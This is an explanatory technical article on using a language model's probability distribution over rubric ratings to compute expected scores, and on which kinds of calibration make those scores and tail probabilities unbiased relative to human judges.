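# When a language model's predicted distribution over rubric ratings gives an unbiased expected score

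## Rating a text with probabilities instead of a single number

A rubric is a list of questions for assessing a text, each with a fixed set of allowed answers, usually points on a short numerical scale. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and companies that build chatbots use them to check how well their chatbots serve users. Human judges, who read the text and choose the answers, are slow and expensive, so evaluators now often put the same questions to a large language model, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

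A language model asked to rate a text usually outputs one number, but it first computes a probability for each number it might output. An evaluator can use those probabilities to calculate an average rating, or the chance that the text would get a low rating. Under certain conditions, these quantities agree on average with human judges' ratings.

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, built an evaluation method on this idea and set out the claim in an appendix. They evaluated conversations between a user and an AI assistant about Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. For each of the 250 conversations in their training set, three annotators from a pool of 24 answered nine questions. Eight were about particular qualities, such as naturalness, citations or conciseness, and the ninth was about the user's overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. On the conciseness question,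 1 means that every one of the assistant's responses could have been shorter, and 4 means that all of them had a suitable length. The numbers on the satisfaction question have no such descriptions, only a note that higher is better. The researchers also put the same questions to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a digit. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hashemi and colleagues gave a model a prompt containing the conversation, one rubric question and an instruction to print only "1", "2", "3" or "4", so the next token should be the rating. The evaluator reads the probabilities of those four tokens and can ignore which one the model prints.

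The four probabilities fall slightly short of 1 in total, because the model reserves a little for other tokens. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, corrects this. Suppose the model gives the following values for one conversation, with Z = 0.98:

| Rating | Probability from the model | After dividing by 0.98 | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
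| 3 | 0.392 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Sum | 0.980 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

The third column is a predicted distribution when read as a forecast of a human judge's rating. It lists a probability for each rating the judge might give, and these probabilities sum to 1. The most likely rating is 3. The expected score is the mean of the distribution, 2.9, which is the total of the last column. The tail probability for "2 or lower" is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

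With the prompts in *LLM-RUBRIC*, Z was very close to 1. *LLM-RUBRIC* divides the probabilities by Z when it scores texts with the raw model. It leaves them undivided when it passes them to its calibration network, a small neural network that predicts human ratings from the model's probabilities, so that the network can learn to give less weight to an answer with a low Z.

Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, assigned a nominal probability of 0.00001 to any rating missing from that list. If the model reasons in writing before it rates, the evaluator also has to find the digit that gives the rating, since the reasoning may contain other digits (as in "Step 2"). Several different tokens can also express the same verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing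 the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each answer before normalising.

Written reasoning also changes the distribution itself. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score responses on a nine-point scale, with and without first writing a brief explanation. On one of their two benchmarks, the explanation cut the distribution's average standard deviation from about 10% of the scale's length to about 4%. They think this happens because the explanation has already committed the model to one line of argument, so the probabilities no longer reflect its initial uncertainty.

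Token probabilities are sometimes unavailable. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error returned when they are requested from a reasoning model, though a developer wrote in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did return them with reasoning switched off. Without token probabilities, one can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used 10 samples per question in such cases. Counting adds noise. With 20 samples from the distribution in the table, the estimated expected score would typically differ from the true value of 2.9 by about 0.2 points.

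Decision models, a newer class of systems, return probabilities directly and generate no text. The best known is probably Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access in September 2026. One of its question types, Score, rates an input against a rubric (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with four ordinary LLM judges and found that several of the decision models were better calibrated than any of the four judges. That result concerns choices between two responses, so it may not hold for ratings on a scale.

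Probabilities like those in the table describe a model's output, however an evaluator obtains them. Only a comparison with human ratings can show how they relate to what a person would answer.

### Why the mean, and what it takes for granted

An evaluator who needs a single number has to choose one from the distribution. The choice depends on how one counts errors. Suppose the human rating really does follow the predicted distribution, with mean m and variance v, and the evaluator announces the number c. Then the average squared error is

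average of (rating − c)² = v + (m − c)².

The evaluator can't change the first term. The second is zero when c = m and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best single prediction under squared error, which is why Hashemi and colleagues use it. In the example v is 0.89, so the average squared error is 0.89 for a prediction of 2.9, 0.90 for 3, and 1.70 for 2.

Under other measures of error, a different number is best. The most likely rating, 3, has the highest chance of being exactly right, at 40%, whereas the expected score of 2.9 is never exactly right. The median, also 3 here, minimises the average absolute error, which is 0.70 compared with 0.74 for the expected score.

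The mean also treats the ratings as equally spaced. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not always appropriate, since it makes a prediction of 1.4 for a true rating of 1 exactly as bad as 2.6 for a true rating of 3. For example, one question in their rubric asks whether the number of exchanges in the conversation was right, and its answers are 1 for "fewer would be sufficient", 2 for "more are needed" and 3 for "reasonable". A model split evenly between "fewer" and "reasonable" gets an expected score of 2, which stands for "more are needed", even though the model gave that answer no probability. They say they kept the mean for that question for simplicity.

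The expected score on a verbal scale also depends on the spacing between levels, though less visibly. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, asked Jev to place propositions on ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true", and computed the expected score by giving the levels values from 0 to 1 in steps of one ninth. Porcedda chose this spacing, since the model gave only the probabilities of the levels. A tail probability, such as the probability of a rating at or above a given level, avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the levels.

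### The expected score since G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced an early version of the method in March 2023 in *G-Eval*, a system for rating summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that on some tasks models printed one digit most of the time, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores barely varied. The models also printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties between texts of slightly different quality. Weighting each rating by its probability gave a continuous score. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated these probabilities from 20 samples.

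The gain over printed numbers was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. On a benchmark of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings (Spearman's, on which 1 is perfect agreement in order) rose from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Expected scores also did better in most later comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that the mean picked the response people preferred more accurately than the most likely rating did in 92 of 120 cases. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger rank correlations from expected scores in most runs. It notes that the most likely rating hides how certain a judge is. Two judges can both arrive at 4, one with nearly all its probability there and the other with its probability spread over 3, 4 and 5.

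The expected score is now a common tool. In AI safety research, for example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it to grade how harmful a model's responses are on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge assigns 60% probability to a rating of 30 and 40% to a rating of 40, the score is 34.

These comparisons test only whether a score puts texts in the right order. A judge that rated every text exactly one point too high would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the human ratings. Testing whether expected scores match human ratings in value requires a different measurement.

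### Measuring the gap between prediction and rating

The signed error is the expected score minus the human rating. If the model's expected score is 2.9, the signed error is +0.9 when the judge gives a 2 and −1.1 when the judge gives a 4. No single rating can show that 2.9 was wrong, since the judge can only answer in whole numbers. The bias is the mean signed error over many texts. When it is zero, the expected score is unbiased on average, meaning that the mean expected score equals the mean human rating over that population of texts and judges.

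The more common summary is the root-mean-squared error, or RMSE: square the signed errors, average them and take the square root. It mixes two different faults, because for any set of errors

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

This is the definition of variance, rearranged. Suppose four texts have expected scores of 2.9, 2.1, 3.4 and 1.6, and the judge gives them 3, 2, 4 and 1. The errors are −0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and +0.6, which average to zero, and the RMSE is 0.43. A second system that overshoots every rating by 0.43 has the same RMSE but a bias of 0.43. Subtracting a constant would remove all of the second system's error but would not reduce the first system's RMSE.

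Either figure is informative only on held-out data, meaning rated texts that weren't used to fit the system, because a flexible network can reproduce the ratings it was fitted to and still fail on new ones. Hashemi and colleagues had 741 sets of ratings for their training conversations and used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, fitted the network on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They kept all ratings of the same conversation in the same part. Otherwise, the network could have been fitted to one judge's rating of a conversation and tested on another judge's rating of the same conversation. They also tested the network on 223 conversations between real people and the assistants.

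### The claim in Appendix K

Appendix K of *LLM-RUBRIC* reports that the calibration network's probabilities were well calibrated on held-out conversations. Roughly, when the network gave a rating a probability of 30%, the judge chose that rating about 30% of the time. Hashemi and colleagues infer from this that the expected score "will be approximately unbiased", meaning that "on average over held-out examples, it will match the judge's actual score". They extend the claim to other quantities computed from the same distribution, such as the probabilities that the score is at most 1, at most 2 and at most 3. The claim is approximate because the calibration they measured was close but not perfect.

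The appendix cites the paper's main results table as direct evidence of the match, but that table gives RMSE and correlations, not mean signed error. By the identity above, the size of the bias cannot exceed the RMSE. The paper reports an RMSE below 0.5 for overall satisfaction, so the bias there is less than half a point in either direction, which is a loose limit on a four-point scale. The argument for a tighter limit depends on the calibration of the probabilities and on the inference from calibration to an unbiased average.

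The wording also doesn't specify for which judges or texts the score is unbiased. "The judge" in Appendix K is a particular annotator, since the network makes a separate prediction for each one, but the average is taken over all annotators and conversations together. Hashemi and colleagues note that their plots show calibration only for the dataset as a whole, and that a network that looks calibrated overall could still overestimate probabilities for some topics or judges and underestimate them for others. The strength of the claim therefore depends on what kind of calibration one assumes, and over what population.

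## What it means for the expected score to be unbiased

The average in Appendix K runs over all pairs of a held-out conversation and an annotator who rated it. Imagine drawing one such pair at random. Let Y be the judge's rating, f(y) the probability that the system assigns to the rating y, and F(t) = f(1) + … + f(t) the tail probability for "t or lower". On a scale from 1 to k, the expected score is

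m = 1·f(1) + 2·f(2) + … + k·f(k).

Pr(…) is the share of pairs for which a statement holds, and E[…] is the average over all pairs. "Unbiased on average" means E[m] = E[Y].

### Five kinds of calibration

When a prediction covers more than two possible outcomes, "calibrated" can mean many things. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) mention dozens of definitions in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. Five of them matter for expected scores. The versions below follow those in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), a theoretical paper on which definitions imply which.

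| Kind | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E[f(y)] = Pr(Y = y), for every y | The average probability of each rating equals the share of texts that receive it |
| Per-category | Pr(Y = y, given f(y) = p) = p, for every y and p | Of the texts with a 30% probability of a 4, 30% receive a 4, and likewise for every other rating and probability |
| Threshold | Pr(Y ≤ t, given F(t) = p) = p, for every t and p | Of the texts with a 30% probability of "2 or lower", 30% receive a 1 or a 2, and likewise for every other level and probability |
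| Mean | E[Y, given m = s] = s, for every s | Texts with an expected score of 2.9 receive ratings that average 2.9, and likewise for every other score |
| Full | Pr(Y = y, given the whole of f) = f(y), for every y | Among texts with the same predicted distribution, the ratings follow that distribution |

The definitions differ mainly in how they group texts before comparing predictions with ratings. Marginal calibration puts all texts in one group, while full calibration makes a separate group for each predicted distribution. Full calibration is hard to check because a neural network rarely outputs exactly the same four probabilities twice, so most groups would contain a single text.

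The other three kinds of calibration group texts by a single number, and an evaluator can check them with reliability diagrams. A reliability diagram for one rating plots the share of texts that receive it against the predicted probability, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Per-category calibration requires one diagram per rating, threshold calibration requires one for each level below the top, and mean calibration requires a single diagram of average rating against expected score. The four plots in Appendix K, one for each satisfaction rating, check per-category calibration.

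Papers use different names for these properties. Resin and colleagues call full calibration "auto-calibration" and per-category calibration "class-wise calibration". They also point out that a 2023 paper by Marx and colleagues uses "marginal calibration" for per-category calibration, which is a much stronger property than the marginal calibration in the table.

### Which kinds imply which

The implications run as follows:

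- full → per-category → marginal → unbiased on average
- full → threshold → marginal → unbiased on average
- full → mean → unbiased on average

Full calibration implies the three kinds in the middle because a large group is made up of smaller ones. For example, texts with an expected score of 2.9 may have many different predicted distributions. Under full calibration, the ratings average 2.9 within each of those distributions, so they average 2.9 across the whole group. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) proves this implication for the mean and several other quantities, and also that mean calibration implies an unbiased average.

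Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Under threshold calibration, the predicted probability of a rating of k or lower, averaged over all texts, equals the share of texts rated k or lower. Subtracting the corresponding values for k − 1 shows that the average predicted probability of a rating of exactly k equals the share of texts rated k.

With only two possible ratings, such as yes and no, one probability determines the whole distribution. Full, per-category, threshold and mean calibration are then equivalent, and marginal calibration is equivalent to an unbiased average.

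With three ratings, per-category calibration still implies threshold calibration, because "2 or lower" is the same event as "not 3". But the reverse isn't true, because no threshold isolates the middle rating. Resin and colleagues give an example with perfect threshold calibration in which texts with a predicted 50% probability of a 2 receive a 2 only 20% of the time. With four or more ratings, neither kind of calibration implies the other.

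### From calibrated probabilities to an unbiased average

Appendix K goes from per-category calibration to an unbiased expected score without giving a proof. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that per-category calibration implies marginal calibration. Suppose the system gives a rating of 4 a probability of 10% for 60 texts and 50% for another 40. Under per-category calibration, 6 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 receive a 4, which makes 26 out of 100. The average predicted probability is (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.50) / 100, also 0.26. In general, for any rating y,

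Pr(Y = y) = sum over p of Pr(f(y) = p) × Pr(Y = y, given f(y) = p)

= sum over p of Pr(f(y) = p) × p

= E[f(y)].

The first line splits the texts by their predicted probability. The second replaces each observed share with p, which calibration allows. The third is the definition of an average.

The second step multiplies each of these equations by its rating and adds them up. On a scale from 1 to 4,

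E[Y] = 1·Pr(Y = 1) + 2·Pr(Y = 2) + 3·Pr(Y = 3) + 4·Pr(Y = 4)

= 1·E[f(1)] + 2·E[f(2)] + 3·E[f(3)] + 4·E[f(4)]

= E[1·f(1) + 2·f(2) + 3·f(3) + 4·f(4)]

= E[m].

The third line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another. The inference in Appendix K is therefore valid, and the match is exact if the calibration is exact.

The second step uses only marginal calibration, so Hashemi and colleagues measured more than their claim about the average requires. Relying only on marginal calibration also makes the claim fairly weak, because a system can be marginally calibrated while its predictions for individual texts are poor. If someone randomly shuffled a marginally calibrated system's predicted distributions among the texts, every average would stay the same, and the expected score would still be unbiased.

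Sampling produces a less artificial case. Suppose that for every text in some collection, a human judge has a 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% chance of giving a 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that a model prints each number with exactly these frequencies. An evaluator asks the model once per text and puts all the probability on the number it prints. The evaluator therefore predicts a 3 with certainty for 40% of the texts. Humans also give a 3 to 40% of texts, so marginal calibration holds, and both the expected scores and the human ratings average 2.9. But when the evaluator predicts a 3 with certainty, humans give a 3 only 40% of the time. Asking the model 10 or 20 times per text reduces this overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Resin and colleagues use a general version of this example to separate marginal from full calibration. They stress that it matters in practice because weather ensembles and generative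 neural networks also produce predictions by sampling.

An unbiased average does not imply marginal calibration. Suppose a system predicts a 2 with certainty for every text, while judges give a 1 to half of the texts and a 3 to the other half. The mean error is zero, and the system is even mean-calibrated, since the texts with an expected score of 2 average 2. But no text receives a 2, so the system is not marginally calibrated. On a scale from 1 to 4, marginal calibration requires three independent equations to hold, one for each rating except the last, whose share follows from the others. Zero mean error requires only one equation, in which errors in the shares of different ratings can cancel.

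An evaluator who finds a mean error of zero therefore knows only that the average is right. The predicted share of 1s, for instance, could still be far too low.

### Perfect diagrams and wrong expected scores

A judge can have the right average score and perfect reliability diagrams without being mean-calibrated. Mean calibration requires, for example, that texts given an expected score of 2.0 have an average rating of 2.0. An example in *Hierarchies of Calibration* shows that this can fail, although Resin and colleagues constructed it to separate other kinds of calibration and do not compute the expected scores.

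The example has six equally common kinds of text, labelled A to F, and ratings from 1 to 3. Each entry in the second and third columns lists the probabilities of a 1, a 2 and a 3, in that order.

| Kind of text | Predicted distribution | Actual distribution of ratings | Expected score | Actual mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
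| C | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| D | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| E | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| F | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For the rating 1, the system gives a probability of 0.6 for A, where 60% of the texts receive a 1. It gives 0.4 for B and C, where the shares are 60% and 20%, or 40% together. It gives 0.2 for D, E and F, where the shares are 10%, 20% and 30%, or 20% together. All three points lie on the diagonal. The same is true for the ratings 2 and 3. Threshold calibration also holds, because "1 or lower" is the rating 1 and "2 or lower" is everything except 3.

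The predictions and the ratings also both average 2.0, as the proof requires. But the texts with an expected score of 2.0, kinds C and D, have an average rating of 2.3. The expected scores also put the kinds in the wrong order. Kind E has a higher expected score than C and D but a lower mean rating than either, and the system places kind C in the middle although its texts are the best.

The diagrams don't show this because each groups the texts by the predicted probability of one rating. For kind C, the system overestimates the probability of a 1 by 0.2 and underestimates that of a 3 by 0.2. Kind B has the opposite error in the diagram for the rating 1 and cancels C's, and kind E does the same in the diagram for the rating 3. But B and E have different expected scores from C, so their errors don't cancel C's when the texts are grouped by expected score. C is instead grouped with D, whose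 errors go in the same direction. For C and D together, the average predicted distribution is 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, while the actual distribution is 0.15, 0.40, 0.45.

Gneiting and Resin describe an even smaller case with three equally common predicted distributions and perfect threshold calibration. If its three outcomes are the ratings 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are also perfectly calibrated for each rating, but texts with an expected score of 2.0 again have an average rating of 2.3.

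Such cases prove that per-category diagrams can't guarantee correct expected scores text by text, but they don't show that real judges go wrong in this way. Resin and colleagues found many of their examples by writing the calibration conditions as linear equations and solving for the actual distributions, and a real system would be unlikely to have errors that cancel so exactly. An evaluator who plans to interpret individual expected scores can easily check them by plotting the average human rating against the expected score, which Gneiting and Resin call a mean reliability diagram. In the example, the point for texts with an expected score of 2.0 would sit 0.3 above the diagonal.

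Derr and colleagues define a family of conditions between marginal and full calibration that would exclude the example. One of them groups texts by some property of the predicted distribution, such as its mean, and requires the average predicted distribution in each group to match the ratings there. If the property is the expected score, the condition implies mean calibration, and kinds C and D together fail the condition.

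### A calibrated prediction that cannot tell texts apart

Even a system with full calibration, the strongest of the five, can be useless for telling a good text from a bad one. Suppose a system ignores the text and always predicts the overall distribution of human ratings. In the example above, it would give each rating a probability of ⅓ every time. All texts then share the same predicted distribution, which matches their actual ratings by construction. The system is therefore fully calibrated, and so also calibrated in the four other ways. Its expected score is unbiased on average, but it is 2.0 for every text.

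Gneiting and Resin give the same example for continuous outcomes. One forecaster knows the quantity that the outcome's distribution depends on, and another knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both are fully calibrated, but the first uses more information.

To measure it, they split the average error of a prediction into three parts. For the squared error of an expected score,

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

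Miscalibration is the average squared gap between an expected score and the mean human rating of the texts given that score. Discrimination is the variance of those mean ratings, so it is larger when the system gives different scores to texts that people rate differently. Uncertainty is the variance of the human ratings, which doesn't depend on the system.

In the example with six kinds of text, uncertainty is 0.667. The constant prediction has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its mean squared error is also 0.667. The system in the table has a miscalibration of 0.047 and a discrimination of 0.113, for a mean squared error of 0.600. The system is more accurate than the constant prediction, even though only the constant prediction is fully calibrated. A system that predicted the actual distribution for every kind of text would have an error of 0.550.

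The same pattern occurs in real data. Gneiting and Resin compare two published models that forecast the size of a butterfly population, a simple "null" model and a ridge regression, which uses additional variables. Both are reliable, but the ridge regression discriminates considerably better. So a report that a judge is calibrated, or unbiased, also needs a measure of whether the judge's scores vary with the human ratings.

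### How much bias approximate calibration allows

No real system is exactly calibrated, so the practical question is how much bias a given calibration error allows. For each rating y, let

e(y) = E[f(y)] − Pr(Y = y)

be the amount by which the system overestimates that rating's share. The second step of the proof, with these errors left in, gives

bias = E[m] − E[Y] = 1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + 3·e(3) + 4·e(4).

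Suppose that no error is larger than 0.05 in either direction. Setting all four to +0.05 would suggest a bias of 0.50, but this is impossible. The predicted probabilities and the actual shares both sum to 1, so the four errors must sum to zero. Subtracting 2.5, the middle of the scale, from each rating therefore leaves the total unchanged:

bias = −1.5·e(1) − 0.5·e(2) + 0.5·e(3) + 1.5·e(4).

The largest possible bias is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) × 0.05 = 0.20. Errors of +0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 reach this limit. The system then predicts too many 1s and 2s and too few 3s and 4s, so the expected score is off by 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.20, or 0.20 points too low on average. Errors of the same size can also cancel. With errors of +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, the bias is zero.

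The same error in each rating's probability allows more bias on a longer scale, because probability can shift between ratings that are further apart. An error of 0.05 per rating allows a bias of up to 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and up to 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A ten-point scale therefore needs much smaller errors per rating to keep the bias within a similar limit.

The 0.05 figure comes from Hashemi and colleagues, who report a smoothed expected calibration error (smECE) below 0.05 for each of the four satisfaction ratings on held-out synthetic conversations. Using this figure in the bound requires showing that smECE limits e(y).

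Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, introduced smECE to fix a problem with an older measure, the expected calibration error, which averages the vertical distance between a reliability diagram and the diagonal. The older measure can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose half of the texts receive a 4 and the system gives every text a 50% probability of a 4. The error is zero. If the system instead gives 51% to the texts that receive a 4 and 49% to the rest, its predictions are slightly better, but the error jumps to 0.49 because every text at 51% receives a 4 and no text at 49% does. Practitioners usually sort the predictions into bins to avoid this, but the result then depends on the width of the bins.

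smECE replaces the bins with smoothing. For a single rating, let pᵢ be the predicted probability for the i-th of n texts, and let oᵢ be 1 if the text receives that rating and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation spreads each difference oᵢ − pᵢ over the neighbouring probabilities with a bell-shaped curve K centred on pᵢ, and averages the results:

r(t) = (1/n) × sum over i of K(t, pᵢ) × (oᵢ − pᵢ).

Any part of a bell curve that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back into the interval, so each curve keeps a total area of 1. smECE is the area under |r(t)| from t = 0 to t = 1.

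The width of the bell curve, called its bandwidth, determines how far apart two errors can be and still cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran derive it from the data. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), they use binary search to find the bandwidth that equals the resulting smECE. In the case with 51% and 49%, this gives a smECE of about 0.06, while the older measure gives 0.49. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of calibration in language models, instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 so that its results resemble those from bins of that width.

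The link to bias takes two lines. Because each bell curve has an area of 1, the area under r(t), counting the parts below zero as negative, is the plain average of oᵢ − pᵢ. On the rated texts, this average is the actual share of the rating minus its mean predicted probability, which is −e(y). The area under the absolute value can't be smaller than the size of the signed area, so

|e(y)| ≤ smECE,

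whatever the bandwidth. If smECE is below 0.05 for all four ratings, the bias on those conversations is below 0.20 points. That is a much tighter limit than the half point that follows from the RMSE.

The true bias may be far smaller than smECE, because smECE also counts errors that cancel in the average. Suppose a model gives ten texts a 30% probability of some rating and four of them receive it, while it gives another ten a 70% probability of the same rating and six receive it. The model's probability is too low by 0.1 in the first group and too high by 0.1 in the second, so smECE is close to 0.1, but e(y) is zero. An evaluator who only wants to know the bias can skip smECE and subtract the mean human rating from the mean expected score.

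smECE also doesn't measure how well a system tells texts apart. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tests such measures on medical sensor data, notes that smECE indicates good calibration even for a model that always predicts the same overall distribution. A low smECE also doesn't limit the error among texts with the same expected score. In the example with six kinds of text, smECE over the whole population is exactly zero for all three ratings, but the expected score is still off by 0.3 for the texts where it is 2.0.

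## Tail probabilities and other quantities computed from the distribution

An evaluator monitoring a chatbot may care less about the average rating than about the share of conversations rated 1 or 2. Hashemi and colleagues extend their claim to such shares, and the proof for the expected score also applies to them with one small change.

### A rule for any fixed function of the rating

Let g be a function that assigns a number to each rating. Its predicted value for one text is g(1)·f(1) + … + g(k)·f(k). Under marginal calibration, E[f(y)] = Pr(Y = y) for every rating y. Multiplying each of these equations by g(y) and adding them up gives

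E[g(1)·f(1) + … + g(k)·f(k)] = g(1)·Pr(Y = 1) + … + g(k)·Pr(Y = k) = E[g(Y)].

So the average predicted value of g equals its average actual value. If g(y) = y, the predicted value is the expected score. If g is 1 for ratings 1 and 2 and 0 for the others, the predicted value is the tail probability of a rating of 2 or lower.

The function can also be a table of rewards. Suppose a company values a conversation at −10 if the user gives it a 1, −2 for a 2, 0 for a 3 and +1 for a 4. For the distribution 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, the predicted value is −1.0 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = −1.1. Large entries magnify calibration errors. If the average probability of each rating is off by at most 0.05, the expected score is off by at most 0.20 points, but the average predicted value can be off by as much as 0.05 × (10 + 2 + 0 + 1) = 0.65.

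Hashemi and colleagues allow a reward that sums separate functions of the ratings for different questions and judges. This works if the predictions are marginally calibrated for each question and each judge. They plot calibration only for the satisfaction question, with all judges pooled. A bonus for conversations that get a 4 on both naturalness and citations would also require the probability of that combination, but their network treats a judge's answers to different questions as independent given the text.

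### How tail errors cancel in the mean

Any rating on a four-point scale equals 4 minus the number of levels among 1, 2 and 3 that it is at or below. A rating of 2, for example, is at or below two of them. Averaging over the predicted distribution gives

m = 4 − F(1) − F(2) − F(3).

For the distribution above, this is 4 − 0.10 − 0.30 − 0.70 = 2.9. The same formula links the average human rating to the actual shares at or below each level. Let b(t) = E[F(t)] − Pr(Y ≤ t) be the bias of the tail probability for "t or lower". Subtracting one formula from the other gives

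bias of the expected score = −[b(1) + b(2) + b(3)].

On a scale from 1 to k, the sum runs up to b(k − 1). The minus sign is there because predicting too many low ratings makes the expected score too low.

Tail errors with opposite signs can therefore cancel in the mean. Suppose the human ratings are 10% 1s, 20% 2s, 40% 3s and 30% 4s, while the average predicted distribution is 20% 1s, 10% 2s, 30% 3s and 40% 4s. Both have a mean of 2.9, but b(1) is +0.10 and b(3) is −0.10, and the system predicts twice as many 1s as people give.

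Small errors for each rating can also add up in a tail probability. If each rating's average probability is off by at most 0.05, then b(1) is at most 0.05 in size, and so is b(3), because "3 or lower" includes every rating except 4. But b(2) combines the errors of two ratings and can reach 0.10. Given the calibration errors in Appendix K, the predicted share of conversations rated 2 or lower could therefore be off by as much as 10 percentage points.

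### Quantities that do not inherit the property

Suppose a system predicts a 0.3 probability of a rating of 1 and a 0.7 probability of a 4 for every text, and human ratings follow these probabilities exactly. The system is fully calibrated, and every expected score is 3.1. An evaluator who counts the texts with an expected score of 2 or lower finds none, although 30% of the ratings are 2 or lower, because the cut-off is applied after each text's distribution has been averaged. Averaging the tail probability, which is the predicted probability of a rating of 2 or lower, across texts gives the correct share of 0.3.

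This matters for the dashboard that Hashemi and colleagues propose, which would plot how predicted mean scores are distributed over a set of texts. Such a plot is usually narrower than the distribution of human ratings. Applying the rule to g(y) = y² as well as g(y) = y shows that, under marginal calibration,

variance of human ratings = variance of expected scores + average variance of the predicted distributions.

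In the example the human ratings have a variance of 1.89, and the expected scores have none.

The rule doesn't cover the most likely rating either. In the example, it is 4 for every text, 0.9 above the average human rating. Resin and colleagues define "modal calibration", which requires that among texts with the same most likely rating, that rating is also the most common human rating. The example meets this condition, so even with modal calibration, the average of the most likely ratings can differ from the average human rating.

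Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 bits when one rating is certain and 2 bits when four ratings are equally likely. Hashemi and colleagues suggest it as a measure of the system's uncertainty, but marginal calibration doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. If human ratings of each text follow the distribution 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, their entropy is about 1.85 bits. Predictions that put all the probability on one sampled rating can be marginally calibrated to those ratings, but their entropy is always zero.

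### Flagging single texts

An evaluator might use tail probabilities to decide which conversations a person should review, such as all those with a probability above 0.5 of a rating of 2 or lower. An unbiased average isn't enough for this. An example from Resin and colleagues shows that perfect reliability diagrams for all four ratings aren't enough either. Its original classes have no order, but they can be read as ratings from 1 to 4. The example has four equally common kinds of text, and each distribution lists the probabilities of a 1, 2, 3 and 4.

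| Kind of text | Predicted distribution | Actual distribution | Predicted "2 or lower" | Actual "2 or lower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

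The system gives texts in P a 0.4 probability of receiving a 1, and 40% of them do. It gives texts in Q, R and S a 0.2 probability, and the shares that receive a 1 are 10%, 10% and 40%, which average 20%. The probabilities for the other three ratings also match the observed shares, so all four diagrams are perfect.

The rule flags P and Q. Half of the flagged texts receive a 1 or a 2, but so do half of the others, so the evaluator would do just as well by picking texts at random. As in the example with six kinds of text, errors that cancel within each rating's diagram no longer cancel when the texts are grouped differently, here by tail probability.

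Tail probabilities used to flag single texts therefore need their own reliability diagrams. On a four-point scale, the only one missing from Appendix K is the diagram for "2 or lower". The diagram for "1 or lower" is the same as the one for the rating 1, and the diagram for "3 or lower" is a mirror image of the one for the rating 4.

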